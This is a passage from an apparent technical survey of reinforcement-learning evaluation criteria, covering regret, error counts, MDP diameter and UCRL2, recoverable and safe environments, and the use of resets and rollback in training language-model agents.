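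Adelman and colleagues give an example similar to heaven and hell. An agent that guesses wrong at the start is stuck in a place where the best action gives a reward of 0.5 per step, when it could have reached a place that gives 1. The agent learns from a single reward there that it guessed wrong, and it takes the best available action from then on. Its residual regret is 0, but the undiscounted reward it has lost grows by 0.5 with each step.

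Adelman and colleagues focus on residual regret because it is the only one of the three parts of regret that the agent can still influence at step n. This is a good reason for an agent to ignore the other two when it decides what to do next, but someone choosing an agent before the run begins can still avoid all three. Adelman and colleagues' convergence theorem for Thompson sampling also assumes that the agent can reach all parts of the state space, which excludes traps like the one in their example.

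Liu and Su have a different motive, which is to find a measure suited to agents with limited time. Suppose an agent must pass through N states, losing a reward of 1 in each, to reach a region with higher rewards. An agent with fewer than N steps left should stay where it is, so comparing it with the best long-run average reward would be unfair. This is an argument for a limited horizon, which does not require a benchmark that moves with the agent. One could compare the agent with the best policy for the same T steps from the start, as Leike's definition does.

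### Average loss

Alexander Strehl and Michael Littman proposed another measure in *An Analysis of Model-Based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes* (2008). The value of an agent is an expectation over everything that might happen to it, so nobody can read it off a single run. Strehl and Littman instead use the discounted reward that the agent actually collects between step t and the end of the run at step T:

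loss at step t = V*(sₜ) − (rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γ^(T−t) r_T)

The average loss is the mean of these losses over all T steps. An algorithm meets this criterion if, with high probability, its average loss is below ε once T exceeds some polynomial in the problem's parameters.

Average loss has the same flaw, because its benchmark is again the optimal value of the state the agent has reached. With γ = 0.99 and T = 10,000, the robot that destroys itself by pressing the switch at step 1 loses 100 at that step and nothing later, so its average loss is 0.01. This is lower than the slow learner's average loss of about 5, and lower even than the 0.99 of a robot that works perfectly throughout. The perfect robot's average loss is above zero because, near the end of the run, few rewards remain to compare with an optimal value of 100.

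Average loss has one advantage over the error count. The robot that stepped over a live cable made no errors at ε = 10, but if the cable destroys it at step 1,000, the losses in the preceding steps reflect the missing rewards. These losses total almost 10,000, an average of about 1 over 10,000 steps. However long the robot would otherwise have worked, the total can't exceed 1/(1−γ)², which is 10,000 here, so its average loss over a million steps is only 0.01.

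### Counts and sums when episodes restart

The choice of benchmark matters much less if the environment restarts. Dann and colleagues study tasks divided into episodes of H steps, where the starting state of each episode does not depend on what happened before. They define Δₖ as the expected reward of the best policy for the whole episode minus that of the agent's policy in episode k. Suppose a robot works in shifts of 100 steps, the best policy earns 100 per shift, and a mechanic rebuilds the robot overnight if necessary. A robot that presses the switch at the start of every shift has Δₖ = 100 in each one, so it makes infinitely many errors and has linear regret.

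With restarts, then, both measures detect self-destruction. They still differ in how they treat the sizes of the losses:

N(ε) = the number of episodes with Δₖ > ε

R(T) = Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T

A bound on N(ε) for one fixed ε allows infinitely many losses smaller than ε, as it does in a run without restarts. With ε = 1, if a robot loses 0.9 in every shift, no shift counts as an error, but its regret after a million shifts is 900,000.

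An algorithm can satisfy a regret bound and still make infinitely many large errors, if they are rare enough. Take the bound R(T) ≤ √T, and suppose a robot works perfectly except in shifts whose numbers are squares of multiples of 100 (10,000, 40,000, 90,000 and so on). In each of those shifts it earns nothing, which adds 100 to its regret. After a million shifts it has failed ten times and its regret is 1,000, the most the bound allows. It always satisfies the bound, but N(ε) is infinite for every ε below 100. Dann and colleagues prove that the same can happen with any regret bound that grows without limit, however slowly. Their example is medical treatment, where an algorithm with an optimal regret bound could still give infinitely many patients the worst possible treatment.

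An error bound can be converted into a regret bound, but at a price. Suppose N(ε) is at most C/ε². Each error costs at most H and every other episode costs at most ε, so

R(T) ≤ HC/ε² + εT

The best choice of ε is proportional to 1/T^(1/3), which makes the regret grow as T^(2/3). The best algorithms achieve √T. Over a billion episodes, ignoring constants, the regret is 1,000,000 at the first rate and about 32,000 at the second. The conversion also works only for a T chosen in advance, because for a fixed ε, the term εT grows linearly. He et al. find the same T^(2/3) rate when they convert error bounds for discounted MDPs into their definition of regret, even when the error bound is nearly optimal.

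The two criteria also conflict directly. Dann and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have both sublinear expected regret and a finite error bound for small ε, even in problems with one state and two actions. Suppose a robot chooses between two jobs in each one-step episode. Job 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.55 and 0 otherwise. Job 2 also gives a reward of 1 or 0, but the probability of a 1 is 0.5 in one building and 0.6 in another.

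If the robot has a finite error bound in the first building for some ε below 0.05, then with probability 0.95 it tries job 2 only a limited number of times, say at most 20. Each result from job 2 is at least 0.8 times as likely in the second building as in the first, so any series of 20 results is at least 0.8²⁰ times as likely. The robot therefore also stops after at most 20 tries in the second building with a probability of at least 0.95 · 0.8²⁰, or about 1 per cent. When it does, it loses 0.05 per episode forever, so its expected regret is linear. To avoid this, the robot would have to keep trying job 2 forever, and each of those tries is an error in the first building.

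Uniform-PAC limits N(ε) for all ε at once. It avoids the conflict by allowing a small probability δ of failure in both respects. It excludes the robot that loses 0.9 in every shift, because that robot's N(0.5) is infinite. It also excludes the robot with rare but endless failures, because that robot's N(1) is infinite.

It also gives a good regret bound. Suppose N(ε) ≤ C/ε² holds for every ε. Among the first T episodes, the number with a loss above ε is then at most T and at most C/ε². The sum of the losses equals the area under the curve that plots this number against ε, so

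R(T) ≤ ∫ min(T, C/ε²) dε ≤ 2√(CT)

With C = 10,000, at most 10,000 shifts lose more than 1 and at most a million lose more than 0.1. After 100 million shifts, the regret is at most 2 million, or 0.02 per shift. The bound grows as √T instead of T^(2/3) because we no longer have to pick a single ε and count every loss above it as the maximum loss.

These guarantees hold only with probability 1−δ. In the remaining cases the agent may lose a fixed amount in every episode, so a Uniform-PAC algorithm can still have linear expected regret. If δ = 0.05 and a failed run loses 1 per episode, failed runs add 0.05 per episode to the expected regret.

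Standard algorithms with good regret bounds are not Uniform-PAC, because their uncertainty about an action is proportional to √(log(T)/n), where n is the number of times they have tried it. While an action goes untried, n stays the same and T grows, so the uncertainty slowly rises until the algorithm tries the action again. As a result, the algorithm tries even bad actions infinitely often. In UBEV the uncertainty depends on n alone, roughly as √(log(log n)/n), so it doesn't rise while an action goes untried.

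Dann and colleagues left open the problem of extending Uniform-PAC to runs without restarts. Liu and Su calculate that an error bound holding for all ε at once would improve the converted bound for these runs too, from T^(2/3) to √T. But the converted bound would still limit γ-regret, not regret against the best policy from the start.

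## Resets, ergodicity and diameter in Markov decision processes

Every agent fails in the heaven and hell example because hell has no exit. If an agent can always get back to where the reward is, an early mistake loses it only a limited amount of reward, and a low error count gives some information about how much reward it collects. Sunehag and Hutter make this point about ergodic MDPs, in which the agent can always recover. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* lists periodic resets and communicating MDPs as other common ways of assuming that no error is final. It also lists judging an agent from the states it visits, but this changes only the performance measure, while resets, ergodicity and communication restrict the environment.

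### Four conditions

A robot that moves between an office, a workshop and a cellar can be modelled as an MDP with three states. The important detail is how the robot leaves the cellar, where it earns no reward.

With resets, someone returns the agent to a starting state after every episode, whatever it has done. The cellar can then be where a destroyed robot lies, because a mechanic rebuilds it in the office at the end of each 100-step shift. The robot can have a self-destruct switch, but it loses at most one shift's reward by pressing it.

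An MDP is ergodic if every policy eventually leads from any state to any other. Suppose that at each step, whatever the robot tries to do, it has a 10 per cent chance of ending up in each of the other two rooms. Even a robot that tries to stay in the cellar then leaves it within five steps on average. An ergodic MDP cannot include a self-destruct action, since a destroyed robot stays destroyed under every policy.

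An MDP is communicating as long as some policy leads from any state to any other. Suppose the robot steers perfectly and the cellar has a ladder that it manages to climb on one attempt in 20. A robot that never tries the ladder stays in the cellar forever, so this MDP is communicating but not ergodic. Self-destruction is still impossible, since the robot can get out by switching to a policy that keeps trying the ladder.

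A weakly communicating MDP has a set of states that the agent cannot leave and within which it can get from any state to any other. It may also have transient states, which the agent eventually stops visiting under every policy. The three-state example fits this definition if the cellar is replaced with the crate in which the robot arrives. Every action opens the crate, and the robot can never get back in, but it can always walk between the office and the workshop. An MDP with a self-destruct action is weakly communicating only if "destroyed" is the set that the agent cannot leave and every policy ends there. This is true of a robot whose battery is bound to fail, but not of one that can avoid pressing its self-destruct switch.

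Every ergodic MDP is communicating, and every communicating MDP is weakly communicating. Resets do not quite fit this order, because an MDP with resets need not be ergodic. For example, a robot that never presses the switch never visits the destroyed state. Resets come first because they give the strongest protection, since the environment resets after a fixed number of steps whatever the agent does. The heaven and hell example meets none of the four conditions.

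### The diameter and UCRL2

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, measure how hard it is to get around in an MDP by its diameter:

D = max over pairs of states s ≠ s′ of ( min over policies π of E[number of steps from s to s′ under π] )

In the building with the ladder, the longest trip is from the cellar to the workshop. It takes 20 steps on average to climb out and one more to reach the workshop, so D = 21. The diameter depends on how the robot can move, not on the rewards. It is finite exactly when the MDP is communicating. The minimum in the definition is over all policies, including the fastest one for each trip, so a learner that doesn't yet know how to leave the cellar may need far more than D steps to get out.

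Jaksch and colleagues use the diameter to bound the regret of their algorithm, UCRL2. For every state-action pair, the algorithm records the average reward and the frequency of each next state, and puts a confidence interval around each estimate. It then finds the MDP within these intervals that has the highest achievable long-run average reward, and follows the optimal policy for that MDP. It computes a new policy once it has used some state-action pair as many times under the current policy as it had before adopting that policy.

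The benchmark is the highest long-run average reward in the true MDP, written ρ*. In a communicating MDP it is the same from every starting state, since the agent can always walk to a better one. The regret after T steps is

Tρ* − (r₁ + … + r_T)

The expected reward of the best policy over T steps differs from Tρ* by at most the order of D, so this is close to regret against the best policy from the start. With probability at least 1−δ, the regret of UCRL2 is at most

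34 · D · S · √(A · T · log(T/δ))

for every T > 1. Jaksch and colleagues also prove that, for any algorithm, some MDP with S states, A actions and diameter D causes an expected regret of at least

0.015 · √(D · S · A · T)

provided that S and A are at least 10, D is at least 20 · log S/log A, and T is at least DSA. Take S = A = 10, D = 20 and δ = 0.05. After a trillion steps, the upper bound is about 1.2 × 10¹¹, or 0.12 per step, and the lower bound is about 670,000. After a billion steps, the upper bound is still larger than all the reward there is to lose. Most of the difference comes from the constants, and apart from these and logarithms the bounds differ by a factor of √(DS), here about 14. *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2019) removed that factor with a variant called UCRL-V. The dependence on D itself has to stay, because the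 lower bound contains it too.

There is also an error count for UCRL2. Jaksch and colleagues call a period between two policy changes ε-bad if the agent's reward falls short of ρ* by more than ε per step on average. With high probability, the number of steps in ε-bad periods is at most

34² · D²S²A · log(T/δ)/ε²

Kakade's error count compares the agent with the best it can still achieve, but the optimal average reward ρ* is the same wherever the agent is. A robot that stayed in the cellar would therefore keep adding to the count. This means a low count implies low regret, and Jaksch and colleagues derive one from the other.

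### Where the proof needs a way back

UCRL2 loses reward when its model is wrong about where an action leads. The loss is roughly the error in the predicted probabilities multiplied by how much better one state can be than another. The proof therefore needs a limit on this difference between states.

Let u(s) be the highest total reward the agent can expect over the next i steps from state s, in the most favourable MDP it still considers plausible. Jaksch and colleagues show that u(s″) − u(s′) ≤ D for any two states. An agent in s′ can travel to s″, which takes at most D steps on average, and then follow the best policy from there. It misses at most D of the rewards on average, so its expected total is at least u(s″) − D. Since u(s′) is the highest expected total from s′, it must be at least this large. The trip is available in the optimistic model because, with high probability, the true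 MDP is among the plausible ones.

After n visits to a state-action pair, the estimated distribution of next states is off by about √(S/n). Over T steps spread across SA pairs, these errors add up to about S√(AT), and multiplying by the diameter D gives the bound. If a destroyed robot cannot be restored, the difference in future reward between an intact robot and a destroyed one can be as large as i, the number of steps remaining, so no fixed number can replace D.

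### States that the agent cannot reach

The diameter is infinite if even one state is unreachable, including a state the agent never needs to visit. This happens easily when a designer lists states by combining variables. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a simulated taxi whose state consists of its own position, the passenger's position and the destination. Of the 500 combinations, 100 can never occur in a run. UCRL2 assumes that an unvisited state gives the maximum reward and that some action might lead there. It can never collect data from an impossible state to correct these assumptions, so it keeps searching for a way in. In the experiment, this search made its regret grow linearly, even though the taxi was never trapped.

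Fruit and colleagues' own algorithm, TUCRL, temporarily gives up on such states. At step t, it treats a move to an unvisited state as impossible if it has tried the relevant state-action pair more than about √(t/(SA)) times. With 3 states and 2 actions, this threshold is 100 tries at step 60,000 and 1,000 tries at step 6 million. Because the threshold keeps rising, TUCRL occasionally resumes the search, so it does not permanently overlook a room that is merely hard to reach. Its regret may grow linearly at first, but after that it grows at most as D′S′√(AT), up to logarithms, where S′ is the number of states that communicate with each other and D′ is the diameter of that set.

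Fruit and colleagues present TUCRL as the first algorithm that explores efficiently in any finite MDP without prior knowledge. However, their theorem also assumes that the agent starts in a communicating set of states and, in MDPs with several separate parts, can return to its starting state from every state it can reach. Both a self-destruct switch within reach and the heaven and hell environment violate this assumption. TUCRL's guarantee holds when there are rooms the robot cannot enter, but not when there is a room it can enter and cannot leave. Fruit and colleagues consider the assumption fairly common in practice because tasks with resets satisfy it.

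Unreachable states can increase regret even when they are harmless. Suppose a robot can either work in the office for a reward of 0.5 per step or push at a jammed door for no reward. Each push opens the door with probability p, and the room behind it gives a reward of 1 per step. If p is positive, the diameter is about 1/p, and if p is 0, the room is out of reach. Fruit and colleagues prove that no algorithm can both keep its regret logarithmic when p is 0 and, for every positive p, achieve sublinear regret within a number of steps polynomial in 1/p. When p is 0, each push adds 0.5 to the regret, so logarithmic regret allows only on the order of log T pushes in T steps. With p = 0.001, the robot needs about 1,000 pushes to open the door. If it pushes ln T times in T steps, it needs e¹⁰⁰⁰ steps to make that many pushes, but if it pushes √T times, it needs only a million. This is why TUCRL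 has regret of order √T.

### Finding a good policy without prior knowledge

We cannot tell from a regret bound when an agent has learned enough to identify a policy whose average reward is within ε of ρ* from every starting state. Stopping a low-regret algorithm after a while and keeping its latest policy can fail, as Tuynman, Degenne and Kaufmann (2024) explain in *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge*. A policy may collect plenty of reward for a very long time before it settles into a poor long-run average, and the agent cannot know in advance how long that time is.

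Earlier algorithms for this problem all required some prior knowledge of the MDP, often an upper bound on the bias span B. This is the most total reward that an agent following an optimal policy can lose, over an infinite run, by starting in one state instead of another. B is at most D, for the same reason as in the proof for UCRL2. Peter Bartlett and Ambuj Tewari had used B in *REGAL* (2009) to bound regret in weakly communicating MDPs, but their algorithm needed an upper bound on B as input. Fruit and colleagues later found a flaw in the proof for the version that didn't need this bound. Tuynman and colleagues prove that no number of samples that depends only on S, A, B and the required precision is enough to estimate B. They estimate D instead, which gave them the first algorithms that need no prior knowledge, one with a simulator and one without.

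Progress since then has been quick. The table leaves out constants and logarithms, and its last column assumes 10 states, 4 actions, ε = 0.1 per step and B = D = 100. Wang (2026), in *Average-Reward Policy Identification from a Single Continuing Trajectory*, proved the result in the last row.

| Source | Access to the MDP | Order of samples | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuynman and colleagues | Simulator | SAD/ε² + S²AD² | 4.4 million |
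| Zurek and Chen | Simulator | SAD/ε² | 400,000 |
| Tuynman and colleagues | One unbroken run | SAD²/ε² + S²AD³ | 440 million |
| Wang | One unbroken run | SA(B+1)/ε² + SAD/ε + S²AD | 480,000 |

Zurek and Chen's result is for the undiscounted version of their direct method, which does not require prior knowledge of D. Wang's algorithm uses no simulator or resets, and its bound counts every step spent moving between states. It saves steps by collecting fewer samples from states that no policy can visit often, since those states have little effect on average reward. Wang proves that, for small enough ε, learning from one unbroken run takes no more samples in the worst case than learning with a simulator, up to logarithmic factors. This answers a question that Tuynman and colleagues had left open.

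Every bound in the table contains D, and Tuynman and colleagues show that an agent without a simulator cannot replace it with the smaller B. In their example, the agent earns reward in only one room and has a tiny probability of falling out of it at each step. To return, it must perform an exact sequence of S−1 actions. A policy with the wrong sequence does well until the first fall and never earns anything again, so its long-run average reward is 0. The agent cannot learn the sequence until it has fallen. With 11 states, 4 actions and ε = 0.1, it needs on the order of 4¹⁰/0.1, or about 10 million, steps, although an agent that knows the sequence returns in ten. B is at most 11 in this example, but D is at least 650,000 because falls are rare.

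*Reaching Goals is Hard* (Chen, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2022) found a similar obstacle in tasks where an agent must reach a goal at the lowest cost. Without a simulator, the number of steps needed to find a good policy can grow exponentially with the number of states. The problem becomes manageable if the agent can reach the goal directly from any state at a fixed cost, much as a robot might call a mechanic for a fixed fee.

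### How far apart discounted values can be

These results concern average reward, but the error count uses discounted values. To relate the error count to performance in a communicating MDP, we need to know how much discounted reward an agent can lose by being in the wrong state.

Take two states s and s′, where s′ has the higher optimal value. An agent in s can travel to s′ by the fastest policy and act optimally from there. Let τ be the number of steps this takes, so that E[τ] ≤ D. Rewards along the way are never negative, and the agent's reward from s′ onwards arrives τ steps late. Therefore

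V*(s) ≥ E[γ^τ] · V*(s′)

Since V*(s′) is at most 1/(1−γ), it follows that

V*(s′) − V*(s) ≤ E[(1 − γ^τ)/(1−γ)] = E[1 + γ + … + γ^(τ−1)] ≤ E[τ] ≤ D

because the sum has τ terms and none of them exceeds 1. The optimal values of any two states thus differ by at most D. In the building with the ladder, with γ = 0.999, values can be as high as 1,000, but being in the cellar costs at most 21.

We can now turn a count of errors into a promise of reward. Along a long run of the policy with the best average reward, the discounted values average ρ*/(1−γ). At least one state therefore has an optimal value that high, and no other state is more than D below it. At every step that is not an error,

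V(π, hₜ) ≥ ρ*/(1−γ) − D − ε

Multiplying by 1−γ converts this into reward per step. Suppose the agent has a sample complexity of Λ. Each error costs at most 1, and the last rewards of the run add a correction of at most 1/(1−γ). With a probability below δ, the agent makes more than Λ errors and may lose up to 1 at every step. Altogether,

Tρ* − E[r₁ + … + r_T] ≤ Λ + 1/(1−γ) + (1−γ)(D + ε)T + δT

The first two terms matter less as T grows. With D = 21, γ = 0.999 and ε = 10, the third term is 0.031 per step, so the agent's average reward per step eventually comes within about 0.03 + δ of the best possible. With γ = 0.95, the effective horizon is only 20 steps and the third term is more than 1 per step even if ε is 0, so the inequality gives no guarantee. The error count is informative about long-run reward when D is much smaller than the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ).

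### A way back that is too long

An agent with a short horizon can ignore a distant exit. Suppose a robot starts in a room where it receives a reward of 1 per step, and one wrong step, which gives no reward, leads to a second room where the reward is 0.001 per step. The way back is a corridor that takes 1,000 steps, also without reward. This MDP is communicating, with diameter D = 1,000. From the second room, staying forever has value 0.001/(1−γ), and walking back has value γ¹⁰⁰⁰/(1−γ).

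| γ | Effective horizon | Value of staying | Value of walking back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.004 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1 | 368 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 10 | 9,048 |

With γ = 0.99, staying is optimal. If ε = 1, a robot that takes the wrong step and stays makes one error, like the robot that pressed the self-destruct switch. After a million steps, its total reward is about 1,000 and its regret is about 999,000. The theorem that values differ by at most D is true here but useless, since no two values can differ by more than 100 anyway.

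With γ = 0.9999 and ε = 100, the same robot makes an error at every step it spends in the second room. A robot that turns back at once makes only one error, the wrong step, and its regret stays at 1,001. The values of the two rooms differ by 952, close to the limit of 1,000.

The break-even point is γ = 0.9931, an effective horizon of about 145 steps. This is much shorter than the corridor because the reward in the first room is a thousand times the reward in the second. If the second room's reward were 0.5, the robot would need a horizon of about 1,400 steps before it walked back. The diameter therefore gives a safe rule for choosing γ, but the horizon the robot needs also depends on the rewards.

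Lengthening the horizon makes learning harder. If ε stays the same, the lower bound on the error count, SA/(ε²(1−γ)³), is a million times as large for γ = 0.9999 as for γ = 0.99. If ε grows in proportion to the highest possible value, from 1 to 100, the bound is still 100 times as large. UCRL2 maximises average reward, so it has no discount factor to choose, but its regret bound grows in proportion to D.

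### Resets in current practice

Software agents built on language models often train under conditions close to those assumed in the theory of resets. *Belayer* (2026), which presents a system for recovering interrupted training runs, describes the usual setup, in which the model alternates between writing text and using tools in a sandbox. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment whose files and running programs the system can save and restore. An agent that deletes every file in its sandbox loses only that episode's reward, because the next episode starts from a fresh copy.

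*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from such training, treats this as a strict rule for agents that operate websites. They should train only on a copy of the site or with simulated back-ends, because an exploring agent will try actions that nobody anticipated. An agent with a real delete button could "fire an irreversible action ten thousand times at 3 a.m." Only the finished agent may use the live system, with limits on its permissions and rate of action, and with a human confirming risky steps.

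Resetting a simulator makes errors in it recoverable, but what the agent learns there may not transfer. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when agents trained repeatedly in one unchanging simulator, their training reward rose while their performance on other tasks fell. Resets can also make destructive behaviour optimal. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 0.5 per step for normal work and 1 for a job that wrecks it. If it is repaired after 100 steps, the optimal policy is to do that job at the last step. Outside the simulator, without repairs, a robot following the same policy would lose all the reward it could have earned afterwards.

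Some developers are extending resets to agents at work. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes an agent that can request a return to a saved checkpoint. The system restores the environment and the agent's working context but keeps notes on what the agent learned from the failed attempt. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar tool that restores the files in the agent's workspace. On 82 engineering tasks, agents with this tool completed more tasks than agents that continued without going back, restarted from the beginning with notes, or had a second model check each action for safety.

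Zhuang and colleagues state that their tool cannot undo network requests, calls to external services or anything else outside the workspace. The files on their own may form a communicating MDP with a small diameter, since a single rollback can reverse hundreds of steps. But if the state includes whether a customer has received an email, no policy leads from "received" back to "not received".

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, say that an agent can restore an earlier state exactly only if a complete record of that state exists, the agent can write it back without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. They classified 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that do more than read information, they put 115 in the least reversible class, which includes any deliberate delivery of content to outsiders. These labels are drafts and only a rough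 guide. When one of the two authors reviewed a sample with AI assistance, he agreed with 75 of 148 labels and rated another 67 tools as harder to undo than the draft labels did.

Their experiments also show that a restored state may not be the one we want. If a colleague edits a file after the agent has changed it, restoring the agent's saved copy erases the colleague's work. This cannot happen in an MDP with a single agent, because nothing of value changes while the agent is returning to the earlier state.

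Machines that act in the physical world may have no checkpoint to return to. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* points out that a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly later. Training only where every error is recoverable does not remove the problem, because a sufficiently general agent will meet unfamiliar situations after deployment and have to learn about them where its errors are permanent.

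## Safe, value-stable and recoverable environments

Resets, communication and a finite diameter all concern how an agent gets back to a state. If the environment depends on the whole history, there may be no state to go back to, since no history occurs twice. Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, argue that it is enough for an agent to be able to return to a high level of reward, even if it never returns to the same state. Several conditions make this idea precise, and they differ in how they measure reward and in how much of it an agent may lose on the way back.

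### Safe environments

Sunehag and Hutter call an environment safe if the optimal value is the same after every history that can occur:

V*(h) = v for every possible history h

Suppose a robot predicts every day whether it will rain the next day, and gets a reward of 0.8 if right and 0 if wrong. The weather follows a fixed rule that may depend on all past weather in any way, but not on the robot's predictions. An agent that knew the rule would always be right. With γ = 0.99, the optimal value is therefore 80 on every day, however many wrong predictions the robot has made, and the environment is safe with v = 80.

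The rich building is not safe, although the robot can walk freely between its two rooms, because the optimal value is 99 in the office and 100 in the workshop. The definition is stricter than it looks. If every action leads to histories with the same optimal value v, then

v = (highest expected reward for the next step) + γv

so the highest expected reward for the next step is always (1−γ)v. In the rain example this is 0.8. An agent that knows a safe environment never has to plan ahead, because it can simply take the action with the highest expected reward at each step. An unpaid walk to a better job already violates the condition.

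### What an error bound guarantees in a safe environment

Sunehag and Hutter describe error bounds as "directly meaningful" in safe environments. We can work out how much reward such a bound guarantees. Write Vₜ for the agent's value V(π, hₜ). This value is the expected reward for the next step plus γ times the value after it, so

E[rₜ] = E[Vₜ] − γE[Vₜ₊₁]

Adding this up over the first m steps gives

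E[r₁ + … + r_m] = (1−γ) · E[V₁ + … + V_m] + γE[V₁] − γE[V_{m+1}]

The last two terms together are at least −γ/(1−γ), because no value is negative and none exceeds 1/(1−γ).

Now suppose the agent has a sample complexity of Λ. With probability at least 1−δ, it makes at most Λ errors, so at least m−Λ of the values V₁, …, V_m are at least v−ε. The other values are at least 0, and so are all the values in the runs where the bound fails. Therefore

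E[r₁ + … + r_m] ≥ (1−δ)(1−γ)(v−ε)(m−Λ) − γ/(1−γ)

Take γ = 0.99, v = 80, ε = 5, δ = 0.05, Λ = 10,000 and a run of one million steps. The best policy earns 0.8 per step.

| | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Best policy | 800,000 |
| Loss if 10,000 steps earn nothing | −8,000 |
| Loss if the value is 5 too low at all other steps | −49,500 |
| Loss if 5 per cent of runs earn nothing | −37,125 |
| Correction for the end of the run | −99 |
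| Guaranteed to the agent | 705,276 |

As the run gets longer, the errors and the final correction matter less, and the guarantee approaches 0.71 per step, which only a smaller ε or δ can raise.

A safe environment makes an error bound useful, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will achieve one. For any deterministic method of predicting rain, there is a sequence of weather that makes its prediction wrong every day. Ryabko and Hutter use such sequences to show that no policy can learn the class of all deterministic prediction tasks, even though an agent can recover fully from past mistakes in each task.

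### The step that fails when the optimal value can drop

Most of the calculation holds in any environment. The formula for the sum of rewards does not depend on safety, and at every step that is not an error, Vₜ is at least V*(hₜ) − ε by definition. We need safety only to replace V*(hₜ) with the constant v. Without safety, we can only compare the agent's values with an optimal value that its own actions may have lowered.

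Suppose the agent makes its 10,000 errors early and breaks an irreplaceable tool at step 100,000, after which the optimal value is 20 instead of 80. The first 90,000 steps without errors still have values of at least 75, but the remaining 900,000 have values of at least 15. The guarantee becomes

0.95 · 0.01 · (90,000 · 75 + 900,000 · 15) − 99 = 192,276

If the agent destroys itself at the first step, the optimal value is 0 from then on, and the error bound does not guarantee any reward.

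Small drops in the optimal value weaken the guarantee only slightly. If the optimal value never falls more than c below v, we can replace v with v−c, which lowers the guarantee by at most (1−γ)c per step. In a communicating MDP, c is at most the diameter.

### Value-stable environments

Ryabko and Hutter measure success by the undiscounted average reward over an infinite run. They compare two people in the same environment. One has acted optimally from the beginning, while the other took k possibly bad actions before realising what the environment is like and acting as well as possible from then on. The environment is value-stable if the second person can catch up with the first, apart from a loss that grows more slowly than k.

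Formally, let r*₁, r*₂, … be a sequence of numbers whose average converges to the best possible average reward. They stand for the expected rewards of the person who never made a mistake. For every k and every history h before step k, there must be a policy whose rewards satisfy, for all n and all ε > 0,

P( (r*ₖ + … + r*ₖ₊ₙ) − (rₖ + … + rₖ₊ₙ) > d(k, ε) + nε | h ) ≤ φ(n, ε)

Here d(k, ε) is the permitted loss, and d(k, ε)/k must go to 0 as k grows. The term nε allows for random variation, where ε is now a reward per step. The probabilities φ(1, ε), φ(2, ε), … must have a finite sum and may not depend on the history.

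Finite communicating MDPs are value-stable, because the way back to a good state takes a limited number of steps on average, however long the agent has gone astray. (Ryabko and Hutter call these MDPs ergodic, but they require only that some policy visits every state infinitely often.)

The following environment, slightly simplified from one of their constructions, fails the condition. A tower has infinitely many floors, and a robot earns 1 per step for working on the ground floor and nothing anywhere else. It can climb or descend one floor per step. After climbing for 1,000 steps, it needs 1,000 steps to get back, so the loss is as large as k. If every floor has a slide to the ground floor, the robot can return in one step and the environment is value-stable.

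The speed of recovery matters because an agent that does not know its environment has to keep testing alternatives. Ryabko and Hutter show this with a class of environments in which a robot can work for a reward of 0.5 or search for treasure. One environment has no treasure. In environment s, searching brings a reward of 1 per step once the robot has worked for at least s steps and then searched for more steps in a row than it has ever worked.

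A robot that has worked for 1,000 steps needs to search for 1,001 steps without reward to find out whether s is 1,000 or less, which halves its average reward. If it finds nothing, s may still be larger, so it has to work more and then search for even longer. If it keeps alternating like this in the environment without treasure, its average repeatedly falls to 0.25 or below. If it stops searching, there is an environment in which it gets at most 0.5 per step instead of 1. No policy achieves the best average in all of these environments, although the robot can always still reach that average.

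This dilemma does not arise in value-stable environments. Ryabko and Hutter prove that for any countable class of them, some policy achieves the best long-run average reward in every member. The policy acts on the first environment on its list that fits the evidence, and occasionally tests another in which it could earn a higher average. Either the agent earns that higher average or the evidence rules out one of the two environments. Because the agent recovers quickly from each test, the share of reward it loses to testing approaches zero.

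Value-stability is sufficient for this result but not necessary. If we remove the environment without treasure from the class above, a robot can succeed in every remaining environment, even though none of them is value-stable.

### Environments without traps

Ryabko and Hutter also study a weaker condition, which requires that the best average reward remain achievable after every history, however long recovery takes. They call it recoverability, but Leike later used that name for a different condition, so "trap-free" is clearer here. More precisely, after every history, some policy's average reward must keep returning arbitrarily close to the highest level that any policy can keep returning to.

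Every value-stable environment is trap-free, but the tower without a slide is trap-free and not value-stable. For a countable class of trap-free environments, Ryabko and Hutter prove the weaker result that some policy comes arbitrarily close to the best average infinitely often, though its average may be much lower in between.

The heaven and hell environment is not trap-free. For environments with traps, Ryabko and Hutter define a worst-case value, which is the long-run average reward that an agent can still obtain regardless of its past actions. They show that an agent can achieve at least this value under a condition similar to value-stability. If the best job in a building gives a reward of 1 per step and a cellar that the agent cannot leave gives 0.2, the guarantee is 0.2, while in heaven and hell it is 0.

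### Recoverable environments

Leike keeps discounting but allows it to take other forms than powers of γ. Let w₁, w₂, … be the weights of the rewards at steps 1, 2, …, and let Wₜ be the sum of all weights from step t on. The relative value of a policy is then

U(π, hₜ) = E[ wₜrₜ + wₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + … ] / Wₜ

This is a weighted average of future rewards and lies between 0 and 1. With geometric discounting, wₜ = γᵗ and U is simply (1−γ)V. Write U* for the highest relative value that any policy can still reach, and π* for the optimal policy. An environment is recoverable if

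max over all policies π of | E[U*(hₜ) under π*] − E[U*(hₜ) under π] | → 0

One agent acts optimally from the start, while another acts as badly as possible until step t and optimally after that. As t grows, the difference between their expected values from step t onward must go to zero.

The rain example is recoverable, since both agents can always expect 0.8 per step. The heaven and hell example is not recoverable, since the difference is 1 at every t.

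### Fixed and growing horizons

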